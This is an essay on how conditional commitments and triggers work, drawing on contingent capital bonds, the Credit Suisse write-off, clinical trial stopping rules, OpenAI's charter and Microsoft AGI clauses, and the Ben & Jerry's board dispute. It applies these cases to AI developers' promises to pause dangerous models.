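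The opposite problem arises when conversion adds $2 to the value of each existing share. Suppose a share is worth $3.50 without conversion and $5.50 with it. If traders expect conversion, they pay $5.50, which is too high to trigger it. If they don't expect it, they pay $3.50, which triggers it. Either expectation proves wrong, so there is no stable price.

Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019), in *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger*, found an error that invalidates the first theorem in the published version of Sundaresan and Wang's paper (2015). They also built a model of a price trigger in the same framework, with exact formulas for share and bond prices. The problem is therefore less general than Sundaresan and Wang suggested, but it does arise in the simple examples above, which Davis and colleagues based their experiment on.

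The experiment involved 424 students at a university in Virginia, over 34 sessions in 2010 and 2011. In each session, ten traders bought and sold an asset whose value changed every round and ranged from $2 to $8 in laboratory money. Six traders saw the true value and four saw a figure 60 cents lower, but none knew which group they were in. Conversion was the right outcome only if the true value was below $5.

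Under a fixed trigger, conversion was automatic if the median price was below $5. In other sessions, three students acted as regulators. They saw only the median price, and each earned $10 in laboratory money for deciding correctly whether to convert. The computer picked one of their decisions at random and applied it. In a third set of sessions, the regulators also saw the price of tickets that paid out if conversion took place. This price showed how likely traders thought conversion was.

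Prices differed from the true value by an average of about 14 to 28 cents when conversion was impossible. Allowing conversion made them much less accurate, and wrong decisions were common when the true value was close to $5. The table shows how often conversion happened when it should not have, or failed to happen when it should.

| Who decides | Conversion adds $2; true value just below $5 | Conversion adds $2; true value just above $5 | Conversion takes $2; true value just above $5 |
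|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 58% | About 8% | 67% |
| Student regulator | 34% | 50% | 45% |

The regulators did much worse than the fixed trigger in the middle column, and that difference was statistically significant. Their apparent advantages in the other two columns were not. The regulators also made mistakes across a wider range of values, while errors under the fixed trigger were concentrated near the threshold. Davis and colleagues therefore preferred the fixed trigger, although they found no method that was best in every case.

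The tickets helped least where the regulators most needed help, which was at values just above $5 when conversion added value. A ticket paying $1 traded there at an average of 52 cents, which implied that conversion was about as likely as not, and the regulators made as many mistakes as before.

The regulators in this experiment had no reason to favour either outcome and could not put off a decision. In a further experiment, Davis and Prescott (2017) included regulators who were biased, had their own information or could delay. When conversion reduced the value of existing shares, leaving the decision to regulators led to fewer mistakes than the fixed trigger, particularly if they were biased against converting or had their own information. When conversion increased the value, the fixed trigger did better in both of those settings and when regulators could delay.

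Pausing a model usually reduces a company's value, so the first of these cases looks closer to an AI developer's. But this doesn't justify trusting executives who are reluctant to pause. Bias against converting probably helped because the main risk in the experiment was needless conversion, whereas failing to stop a dangerous model may do far more harm than stopping a harmless one. The advantage of having one's own information is more relevant, and suggests that whoever rules on a trigger should be able to commission tests as well as read the developer's scores.

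Most capability test scores should not react to an expected pause the way share prices can, because the expectation doesn't change what a model knows about biology. But if a high score would delay a launch, the team running the test has a reason to try less hard to draw out the model's abilities. Similarly, a trigger based on the number of reported incidents would give staff a reason to report fewer.

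Promises that depend on what rivals do are the most similar to a price trigger. Each developer has to delay a dangerous model if it expects the others to be careful, but not if it expects them to be careless. Whichever expectation all the developers share therefore turns out to be correct. Clearer thresholds would not determine which outcome occurs.

McDonald (2011), in *Contingent Capital with a Dual Price Trigger*, proposed bonds that convert only if the bank's own share price and an index of financial firms are both low. As with the two tests in the earlier example, requiring both conditions reduces false alarms but misses some real trouble. The bonds would not convert if one bank failed while the others were healthy. Similarly, an AI developer that must stop only if its model is dangerous and its rivals are careful could continue with a dangerous model if its rivals were careless.

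### The disputed Credit Suisse bonds

Even a trigger that depends on a public event can leave people arguing about whether it has occurred. On 19 March 2023, as part of the rescue takeover of Credit Suisse by its Swiss rival UBS, the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to write off bonds with a face value of about 16.5 billion Swiss francs. Under the bonds' terms, holders would lose everything in a "Viability Event", in particular if the bank received extraordinary government support. FINMA (2023) argued that this had happened when Credit Suisse received emergency loans backed by a federal guarantee.

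Credit Suisse itself had read the terms differently. CDBF's *The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law* (2025), a Swiss legal commentary, mentions an email from 4.24 that afternoon in which the bank said the terms did not allow a write-off. About 3,000 investors later appealed.

The bondholders won the first court ruling in October 2025. According to the Federal Administrative Court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025), the Viability Event had not occurred. Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements, and the government's loans had supplied cash to pay departing customers without adding to the bank's capital. The bondholders had not negotiated the unclear wording, so the judges interpreted it in their favour.

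On the day of the rescue, the Swiss government had tried to cover this risk with an emergency rule that authorised FINMA to order the write-off. The court found the rule unconstitutional, partly because the government could not pass on its emergency powers in this way and because taking the bondholders' property required proper compensation.

CDBF criticises the court for separating cash from capital when customers were losing confidence in the whole bank. In the authorities' view, Credit Suisse could not have survived the weekend without a massive injection of capital. The write-off also helped persuade UBS's board to accept the merger. The bonds had already fallen to about 30% of their face value, so investors evidently knew they might lose their money. They had less reason to expect that they would get nothing while Credit Suisse's shareholders received something.

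FINMA and UBS have appealed the ruling, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*. Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds* explains that Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court has suspended the ruling in the meantime, so the bonds remain worthless. Some bondholders also sued Switzerland in New York for about $370 million. SRF's *US-Berufungsgericht lehnt AT1-Klage gegen die Schweiz ab* reported that an appeals court rejected their case in July 2026 because Switzerland had acted as a regulator and was therefore immune.

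Although experienced lawyers and bankers drafted these bonds for a market that regulators watched closely, the bank, its regulator and a court still disagreed about what "government support" meant. AI developers' conditions, such as "adequate" safeguards or a "significant" lead, are much vaguer. A developer could reduce the problem by attaching worked examples to a clause. If Credit Suisse's terms had stated whether an emergency loan counted as government support, much of the argument would have been unnecessary.

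Another solution is to name somebody whose ruling settles the matter. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that British and EU law do not require triggers like the one in Credit Suisse's bonds. Legislation there lets the authorities write off such bonds themselves. Investors can still challenge an official's decision, but they cannot argue that an unclear contract left the official without the power to make it.

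The write-off took effect within hours, in time for the rescue, and lawyers have argued about it ever since. If the court finally rules against FINMA, the bondholders can still be compensated. An AI developer that paused a model before settling the arguments could likewise correct most mistakes. Releasing the model first is riskier, because the developer might be unable to retrieve copies or undo the harm.

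### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medical researchers have a long-established way of combining a fixed threshold with human judgement. They often check the results of a large trial several times before it ends, in case the treatment is harmful or so effective that withholding it would be wrong. Repeated checks raise the risk of a false positive. If a treatment has no effect, applying the usual 5% standard once gives researchers a 5% chance of wrongly finding one, but applying it five times and stopping at the first positive result raises that chance to about 14%.

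They therefore set a stricter boundary in advance. Under a method that Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979, the first of five examinations requires a result so extreme that chance would produce it in only about one in 200,000 trials. Early results have to be overwhelming because they rest on few patients. The requirement gradually relaxes until, at the last examination, chance would produce a sufficient result in about 4% of trials.

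In many large trials, an independent committee sees these interim results while the sponsor does not. If the results cross the boundary, the committee must seriously consider whether the trial should stop, but stopping is not automatic. The committee also considers side effects, the quality of the data and the findings of other trials, then advises the sponsor, which makes the final decision.

In 2002 such a committee recommended stopping a trial in the Women's Health Initiative, an American study. More than 16,000 women had been assigned to take either combined hormones or a placebo, and they had been followed for about five years on average, out of a planned eight and a half. Breast cancer cases had crossed the boundary for that harm, and an overall index showed more harm than benefit. The fixed limits still allowed stopping for other reasons, and two years later the US National Institutes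 of Health ended a related trial of oestrogen alone early, although its results had not crossed a boundary.

AI developers also test repeatedly, which can lead to both false alarms and missed dangers. With a 5% false-alarm rate, ten independent reviews of harmless models have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A team that wants to launch may also repeat a test until the model passes. If a test misses a real danger 10% of the time, three independent attempts give a dangerous model a 27% chance of passing at least once. A developer should therefore decide beforehand how many tests it will run and count all of them.

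Researchers running a clinical trial can compare treated patients with a control group, and they know how large a difference chance alone would produce. AI developers often have to judge from a few tests whether a model might enable a disaster that has never happened, so they cannot calculate a boundary with nearly as much confidence.

AI developers could copy the way clinical trials restrict access to interim results. A sponsor that hasn't seen the interim data cannot put pressure on the monitoring committee over an unwelcome result. Keeping test results from an AI developer's own staff would be difficult, since they run most of the tests and need the results to fix faults. But outside evaluators could send their findings to the board before management saw them, so that executives could not dispute a result before the board knew about it.

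## OpenAI's clauses on giving up or taking back technology

OpenAI made two commitments that depended on the arrival of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". AGI's arrival is much harder to recognise than a boundary in a clinical trial. In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was about to build AGI, and to help that rival instead. In its contract with Microsoft, its main corporate backer, it arranged for Microsoft to lose rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI had built AGI.

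Neither commitment has taken effect. OpenAI still publishes the charter but has left the promise out of its newer statement of principles. In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their contract to use fixed dates.

### The promise to stop and assist

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, a year before it set up a commercial arm. It feared that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI therefore said it would stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would settle the details in "case-by-case agreements", but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

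The promise makes sense in a race between two laboratories, where each has a reason to skip safety tests because the other might finish first. If the one behind drops out, the leader can take its time, and if the two work together, the leader also gains more safety researchers. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI cited the promise and its cap on investors' returns as parts of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome.

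The charter doesn't name anyone to judge whether the condition holds. OpenAI's executives and researchers would presumably decide, and they would have to conclude that a competitor was both ahead of them and trustworthy. Many of them own shares that would lose much of their value if they reached that conclusion. They would also have to estimate the progress of a company that keeps its best work secret. Asking the rival would not help much, because it could win OpenAI's assistance by exaggerating its progress.

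Even the suggested probability is ambiguous, because "success" could mean building AGI within two years or building it first. Suppose there is a 70% chance that somebody will build AGI within two years. If success means being first, a rival has a better-than-even chance only if it is more than 71% likely to be first when somebody does build AGI (0.5 ÷ 0.7). In a close race between three companies, none would reach that threshold, so OpenAI would have no duty to stop in the kind of race it was most worried about. If success only means building AGI within two years, several rivals might qualify at once, and OpenAI would have to choose between them.

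The charter also gives no test for which rivals qualify. "Safety-conscious" might mean that a project has a better safety record than OpenAI, or that it meets some absolute standard. "Value-aligned" is vaguer because it doesn't specify whose values count. "Project" could cover a government programme as well as a company.

Assistance could include sharing safety research, lending computing power, transferring staff or handing over the models. OpenAI's other contracts have made some of these harder. Until April 2026 Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, so OpenAI might have needed its consent to license a model to a rival. In October 2025 OpenAI also contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. If OpenAI stopped competing, it would still owe that money but might have few products left to sell.

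The details depend on a later agreement, so a rival has nothing to enforce until OpenAI signs one. The clause amounts to a promise to negotiate, with no deadline for starting.

### Whether the condition had been met by March 2026

In March 2026 some readers of the charter argued that the condition had already been met and that OpenAI should stop. Their conclusion followed only if AGI was close, a rival was likely to reach it before OpenAI, that rival deserved help, and the charter imposed a duty in that case.

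OpenAI's forecasts give some support to the idea that AGI was close. In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), Altman and Pachocki wrote that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, exactly two years after the argument appeared. But they expected these systems to work "in tandem with our own researchers", and research is only a small part of economically valuable work. An AI system could transform OpenAI's research and still be unable to run a hospital ward or a building site. A company might well expect automated research within two years without thinking AGI more likely than not.

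The evidence that a rival would reach AGI first was weaker. Anthropic was the obvious candidate. A comparison of OpenAI's old and new principles on index.vn reported in April that Anthropic had released increasingly advanced models, including the tightly controlled Mythos. Investors were valuing Anthropic at around $1 trillion in private share sales, against roughly $850 billion for OpenAI. Those prices reflect expected profits, and a company can be worth more than its competitor without being closer to AGI. A lead of a few months in released models is also weak evidence of what either company has in its laboratory.

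Whether Anthropic deserved help depends on the standard used. Stelling and colleagues had given its safety framework their highest score, and the company had refused the Pentagon's terms. But that score was still low, and Anthropic had dropped its unconditional promise to pause just before the argument appeared. OpenAI could reasonably have considered Anthropic the most careful of its close rivals and still doubted that it was careful enough to be left in the lead.

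The last step, from the condition to a duty, is stronger than OpenAI's cautious wording suggests. The two-year figure is only an example of what a trigger "might be", so the condition could be met without binding OpenAI. But the commitment itself is not qualified in this way, and it applies when a suitable project "comes close". A critic could therefore argue that OpenAI had to act even if the chance of success was below one half.

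The argument makes a good case that OpenAI should have published its own answer, including which rivals it considered and how likely it thought they were to succeed. OpenAI does not appear to have done so. The argument does not prove that OpenAI had broken its promise, mainly because nobody outside the companies could show that a rival was ahead.

### What remains of the promise

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which does not include the promise or mention the charter. It lists democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The closest it comes to the promise is a prediction that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work".

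That sentence is broader than the 2018 promise in one respect, because it covers OpenAI holding back its own work even when no rival is ahead. But it is an expectation, whereas the charter's promise was a commitment. It also has no trigger, and OpenAI could cooperate in this way while continuing to compete.

The index.vn comparison calls the new text a complete reversal on competition and infers that OpenAI would put its competitiveness ahead of wide access to AI. The omission is better evidence of the reversal than of that priority. The passage the comparison quotes is about trading some of users' freedom for "more resilience", which is closer to a reason for caution than a reason to compete harder.

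OpenAI has not withdrawn the charter, and its website still carried the full text, including the promise, in August 2026. But when OpenAI (2026) set out its public policy agenda in June, it described its work as "guided by five core principles", meaning Altman's, and again did not mention the charter. The company therefore has two published statements of its principles, and employees could follow the newer one without learning that the older one contains a promise to stop.

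The promise had a firmer legal basis before the 2025 restructuring. Not For Private Gain pointed out in an earlier letter that the operating agreement of OpenAI's former commercial company put the mission and the charter's principles above any obligation to make a profit. The new company's certificate of incorporation includes the mission but not the charter. In a later statement on the restructuring, the campaign concluded that the promise would be legally binding on the company only if it were in the certificate.

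The agreements with the attorneys general do cover the charter, although the two states describe it differently. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, OpenAI committed to using the charter's principles to carry out its mission. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to publish the charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use". A lawyer in the Delaware office called the charter "one of the key concessions that we got". If OpenAI ignored one of the principles, either state could argue in court that it was not using them. A judge would then have to decide whether a rival was "value-aligned", and the charter contains no guidance on that.

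OpenAI must give California advance notice of a change to its mission, but not of a change to its charter. OpenAI might argue that it could edit the charter as long as it kept publishing it. The attorney general could reply that the company had agreed to publish the text as it stood in October 2025. If assisting another project meant selling a large part of the company's technology, the OpenAI Foundation would also have to consent in writing, as it must for any sale of material assets.

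In his new principles, Altman pledges to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* notes that the adaptability principle also reserves the right to change course. Altman broke the transparency pledge in the same document by giving no reason for leaving out the promise to stop competing and assist.

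His other statements suggest a possible reason. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* quotes him as writing in May 2025 that the cap on investors' profits had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". He was defending removing the cap, but the point applies at least as well to the promise, because if OpenAI withdrew from a race with five entrants, the other four would carry on. By November 2026 OpenAI was also more positive about competition. Its *People must remain in control of the future* credits commercial competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

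That is a reasonable argument for amending the promise, and perhaps for dropping it. OpenAI has instead left the promise on its website and stopped referring to it. Regulators and critics can still quote it, but they cannot find out whether anyone at the company checks if the condition has been met. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI in November 2025 to disclose how it would carry out the promise.

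### How Microsoft's rights came to depend on AGI

The Microsoft clause started as a limit on what OpenAI was willing to sell. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that when Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI announced it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". AGI itself would stay under the nonprofit's control. Altman told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". The nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI at all if it thought that would be best for humanity.

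The companies never published the contract, and descriptions of what Microsoft stood to lose vary. Willison writes that its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void. Not For Private Gain describes a narrower rule that excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights. Under that rule, Microsoft could have gone on selling every model that came before AGI.

| Version | Who could declare AGI | Who gained from a declaration | Who gained from denying it | What would have changed hands |
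|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 wording | OpenAI's board | OpenAI and its nonprofit | Microsoft | Rights to AGI, and possibly to earlier technology, would have stayed with or returned to OpenAI |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | OpenAI's board, once its systems could earn about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI and its nonprofit | Microsoft, though with less at stake | The same rights, but only after OpenAI could pay its early investors in full |
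| October 2025 | OpenAI, if an independent panel agreed | OpenAI | Microsoft | Microsoft's exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to research methods would have ended |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Nobody, on the published terms | Nobody | Nothing; the licence runs through 2032 and the payments through 2030 |

The original clause gave a few nonprofit directors a great deal of power. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* notes that only OpenAI's board could decide to declare AGI. TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* describes the clause as a rather vague trigger that only OpenAI could activate. In theory, the directors had no financial stake in the outcome, but their organisation would have gained control of an enormously valuable technology by announcing that a loosely defined event had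 occurred.

A 2023 agreement reportedly set a numerical test for the vague AGI trigger. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The technology publication The Information reported this in December 2024, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors.

The $100 billion test measured profit rather than capability, though profit is easier to check than a comparison with human workers. OpenAI could in principle earn that much from an office assistant that fell well short of AGI, and it might earn nothing from a system that outperformed people at most work if it withheld that system as too dangerous. The test also required only the "ability" to make the profits, so someone would still have had to forecast future sales. OpenAI was projecting cash losses totalling $115 billion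 through 2029, so Microsoft had little reason to expect a declaration of AGI soon.

The 2019 wording gave the nonprofit a way to keep AGI out of commercial control. The new profit test instead protected Microsoft, which would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay everything it owed the company, however dangerous the technology had become.

### The expert panel of October 2025

OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement on the day OpenAI completed its restructuring. An independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the deal gave Microsoft a 27% stake, worth about $135 billion, in the new company, and that Microsoft's share price rose on the news.

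OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI because it could then stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and the panel could reject a declaration that came too early. But the announcement describes no way for the panel to act before OpenAI made a declaration. If OpenAI preferred not to declare AGI, perhaps because doing so would alarm regulators, apparently neither the panel nor Microsoft could start the process. The announcement also omits who would choose the experts, what evidence they would see and how long they could take.

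The companies had meanwhile reduced the trigger's effect. Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Verification of AGI would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights. It would also have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless that access had already expired at the end of 2030. But Microsoft would have kept the technology, including the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and are needed to run it.

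Microsoft's research rights covered models that OpenAI intended only for internal use. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model it considers too dangerous for the public, but the published terms do not make clear whether it could also have kept that model from Microsoft.

The same agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI independently or with other partners. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology for this before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to limits on computing power, which OpenAI described as much larger than the systems then used to train leading models. OpenAI had given a potential competitor years of access to its models, and the remaining trigger could not have taken back what Microsoft's engineers had learned.

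### Why the companies chose fixed dates

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. The new terms they announced on 27 April, the day after Altman's new principles, mention neither (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI continues to share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft no longer shares revenue with OpenAI.

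Willison concludes that the AGI clause is gone, and eWeek's *Microsoft and OpenAI Rewrote Their Marriage Contract* interprets the payment terms the same way. This is almost certainly right for the payments and the licence. But the announcement does not cover Microsoft's rights to research methods, which could previously end at AGI, or the safety guardrails for later models, so the unpublished contract may still contain provisions on both.

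The companies said the change was meant to provide certainty, flexibility and predictability. Certainty might be worth paying for because estimates of when AGI will arrive can greatly affect the contract's expected value. Suppose that OpenAI's payments come to $8 billion a year for five years, and that verified AGI would end them immediately. Someone who puts the chance of that at 5% a year would expect Microsoft to receive about $34 billion, while someone who puts it at 20% would expect about $22 billion, even if they agreed on everything else about the business. With a fixed end date, both would expect $40 billion.

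In this example, a company that believed AGI was near would be giving up about $18 billion by its own estimate, so it would want something in return. OpenAI received the cap on its revenue-share payments and the freedom to sell all its products through any cloud provider. According to Particle News' *OpenAI–Microsoft deal caps revenue share at $38 billion*, an aggregator's summary, OpenAI pays 20% of its revenue until the payments total $38 billion. If those figures are correct, the payments will stop once OpenAI has taken in $190 billion in revenue, whether or not it has built AGI.

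Exclusivity had also begun to hinder OpenAI. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that in February Amazon announced plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and became the exclusive outside cloud distributor of OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the arrangement but did not go to court. A non-exclusive licence removed the cause of the dispute. Investors considering OpenAI's planned flotation would also find it easier to value a contract that a panel of experts could not upend.

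Fixed dates make good sense for dividing money, since they give neither company a reason to argue about what counts as AGI, but they make much less sense for controlling a dangerous technology. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft's licence will have four years or more to run, whatever tests reveal about the model, and if OpenAI builds it in 2033, the licence will already have expired. The companies could have used dates for the payments and kept a separate trigger, based on danger, for access to the most capable models.

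They had little reason to do that, because the public was not a party to the contract. As in the earlier example of the laboratory and its investor, both sides could gain by dropping a restriction that mainly protected other people. The nonprofit might have objected on the public's behalf, but by then it shared most of its directors with the company that wanted the new terms. Not For Private Gain had already described the end of the nonprofit's right to govern AGI as "a poignant loss", although it recognised that such a right would have been hard to reconcile with a stock market flotation.

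### Choosing who receives the technology

The clause in the Microsoft contract reserved AGI for OpenAI, which already had the technology and certainly wanted to keep it, whereas the charter's clause would have OpenAI help an organisation it does not name. Not naming one was sensible in 2018, since Anthropic did not exist yet. As a result, though, OpenAI would have to choose a recipient during the race, when it would have the strongest motive to find fault with every candidate.

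The recipient also has to agree, and a rival might not want OpenAI's staff, debts or obligations to cloud providers. An agreement between two leading competitors that one will leave the market would also attract competition authorities' attention. Altman said in September 2026 that AI companies need not wait for an exemption from antitrust law before reassuring the public about safety. He was talking about measures such as independent auditors, which are far easier to defend in court than a promise not to compete.

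OpenAI's withdrawal could make the recipient of its technology more careful. If Anthropic were the recipient and OpenAI its only close competitor, the withdrawal would trigger Anthropic's conditional duty to delay. But if a careless developer were also close behind, the duty would not apply, and Anthropic might still feel unable to slow down, even with OpenAI's technology as well as its own.

Success would bring a different danger, because whoever received OpenAI's help might gain an unchallengeable lead and then face less pressure from customers, rivals and perhaps governments. That outcome would conflict with OpenAI's promise in the same charter to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports Altman's more recent view that no single laboratory or country should accumulate outsized power. The Microsoft clause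 had a similar drawback, since it would have kept AGI from one very large company by leaving it entirely with another organisation, whose directors answered to few people.

Altman and Pachocki propose an international organisation that would coordinate the leading AI efforts and make it possible to slow them all down when necessary. The proposal would avoid having to pick a winner. It would also suit OpenAI, which could keep and sell its models until governments set the organisation up. No such body exists, and if one held the technology, people would have the same reasons to worry about its power as about a company's.

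A better hand-off clause could treat stopping a project separately from assisting a rival. OpenAI could agree to pause a competing project on fairly weak evidence that a careful rival was ahead. It could begin assisting the rival by sharing safety research and test results, which would do little harm if it had misjudged the rival. Because OpenAI could not reliably take back model weights, it would be reasonable to require outside approval before transferring them and to make the recipient accept a veto over their use.

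OpenAI could also decide in advance whom it would assist. Each year, its board could ask potential recipients whether they would accept its help and on what terms, then publish a short list of acceptable recipients, with reasons. Some would refuse, and the list might embarrass OpenAI, which competes with everyone on it. But even an empty list would be informative, because it would show that OpenAI had promised to assist somebody without knowing of any recipient it was willing to assist.

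## Mission boards that used their powers: Ben and Jerry's and OpenAI in 2023

Nobody has invoked OpenAI's clauses on giving up or taking back technology, so they provide little evidence of what happens when directors put a mission ahead of a business. Two boards have done this. In 2021 the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker then owned by the consumer goods group Unilever, moved to end its sales in Israeli settlements in the West Bank, but Unilever reversed the decision within a year. In 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, who returned five days later.

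In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) argue from these cases that directors whom investors cannot remove endanger both the investors and the mission. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

Unilever offered $43.60 a share for Ben & Jerry's, or $326 million in all (Unilever, 2000). Ben & Jerry's share price had halved since 1993, which attracted buyers. Its directors insisted that any buyer accept its social mission and an independent board to oversee it, as van den Hoek explains in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (2025). Both companies pledged that the deal would not compromise the mission, Clark reported in *Unilever's Ben & Jerry's Buyout Keeps Activism Intact* (2000).

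Independent directors held nine of the eleven seats on Ben and Jerry's board and chose their own successors. Unilever filled the other two, one of them with the chief executive. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked in writing.

Ben and Jerry's board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and for protecting the brand. Under the main clause, quoted in a campaign presentation hosted by ICCR (2026), a coalition of faith-based investors, the board could stop the chief executive from introducing a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark. A majority first had to reasonably determine that the step was inconsistent with the "Essential Integrity of the Brand".

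Unilever kept control of finance and operations, and every power the agreements did not expressly give the board. It also appointed the chief executive, after consulting two people chosen by the board. All staff reported to the chief executive, so the board could forbid actions but had nobody to carry out its own decisions. Van den Hoek adds that the merger agreement had no procedure for resolving conflicts between the mission and the business, or for changing the structure later.

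The arrangement nevertheless worked for two decades without an open dispute. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. By the board's account, it objected that the closure would devastate the local economy, and Unilever dropped the plan.

### The Israeli licence

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s, and he also supplied the settlements. In 2019 a committee representing the company began investigating the human rights implications of those sales. In July 2020 the board resolved that management should plan to end sales in the settlements. That October the company narrowed Zinger's licence to "the State of Israel", but he continued to supply the settlements. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law left him little choice, because a business there may not refuse customers based on their location.

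On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a sentence saying the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had not agreed to this and protested to NBC News, but it did not control the company's website.

The board's remit was vague enough that the decision could be read as falling inside or outside it. Fried and Reiter argue that it fell outside. They describe the historical mission as concerned with matters such as sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to growth hormones in milk, and note that the company's articles called it "nonpartisan". But the mission statement that van den Hoek reproduces also covers injustice in "international communities" and support for nonviolent ways to achieve peace, and Unilever first responded that it had always recognised the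 board's right to make decisions about the social mission.

At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever's shares lost almost $10 billion in value within a very short period. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall at $20–26 billion over the following months. Neither figure isolates the effect of the announcement, because Unilever published disappointing results around the same time. The state funds sold almost $1 billion of holdings in a company worth about $150 billion. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in September 2022, but by then he had also failed to buy GSK's consumer health business and faced an activist investor on his board.

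Zinger, a licensee whose rights were about to expire, sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by transferring ownership of the Israeli business to him, including the Hebrew and Arabic branding, so he could keep selling in Israel and the settlements indefinitely.

In the *Complaint in Ben Jerrys Homemade Inc. v. Conopco Inc* (2022), the Ben & Jerry's board asked for an injunction, objecting that Unilever had acted without its consent. A judge refused the injunction in August because the alleged harm was too speculative. The two sides settled in December, so no court decided whether a power to block a licence also covered the sale of a whole national business.

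### How the board lost its independent directors

The settlement led to more disputes. Unilever had agreed to give $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, but it could reject her choices on reasonable grounds. It rejected her first choices, and an arbitrator ruled in March 2024 that this was reasonable. The board sued again that November, accusing Unilever of blocking donations and suppressing its statements about Israel and Gaza. It later alleged that Unilever had also replaced the chief executive, David Stever, without the required consultation. Unilever denied breaching the agreement and said the mission had shifted to "one-sided, highly controversial, and polarizing topics". In June 2025, after a disagreement over an audit, Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year.

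In December 2025 Unilever completed the separation of its ice cream brands into a new listed company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The feud may have contributed, but Unilever also had a commercial reason, since ice cream had earned less than half the profit margin of its other categories. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit directors to nine years of service and applied the limit retroactively, which immediately made Mittal and two others ineligible. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January 2026 six of the eight directors had left, and the remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

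The Ben & Jerry's Foundation *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026) cites the merger agreement's ban on removing independent directors unless a majority of their colleagues request it. It also disputes accusations that Mittal breached confidentiality and obstructed an investigation. Magnum's method shows how an owner can try to get around such a ban by changing who is eligible to serve. Turner's proposed Framework for Google anticipated this kind of problem by treating budget cuts and empty seats as changes to the Review Body. The lawsuit was still undecided on 30 June 2026, when the former directors and the charity filed the Ben & Jerry's Foundation *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

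### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board had much more legal power than Ben and Jerry's. Since 2019 the nonprofit's directors had fully controlled the commercial company, and they elected their own successors. OpenAI had warned investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because the mission took precedence over profit.

In November 2023 the board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, the chair; Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Sutskever and the three outsiders formed a majority.

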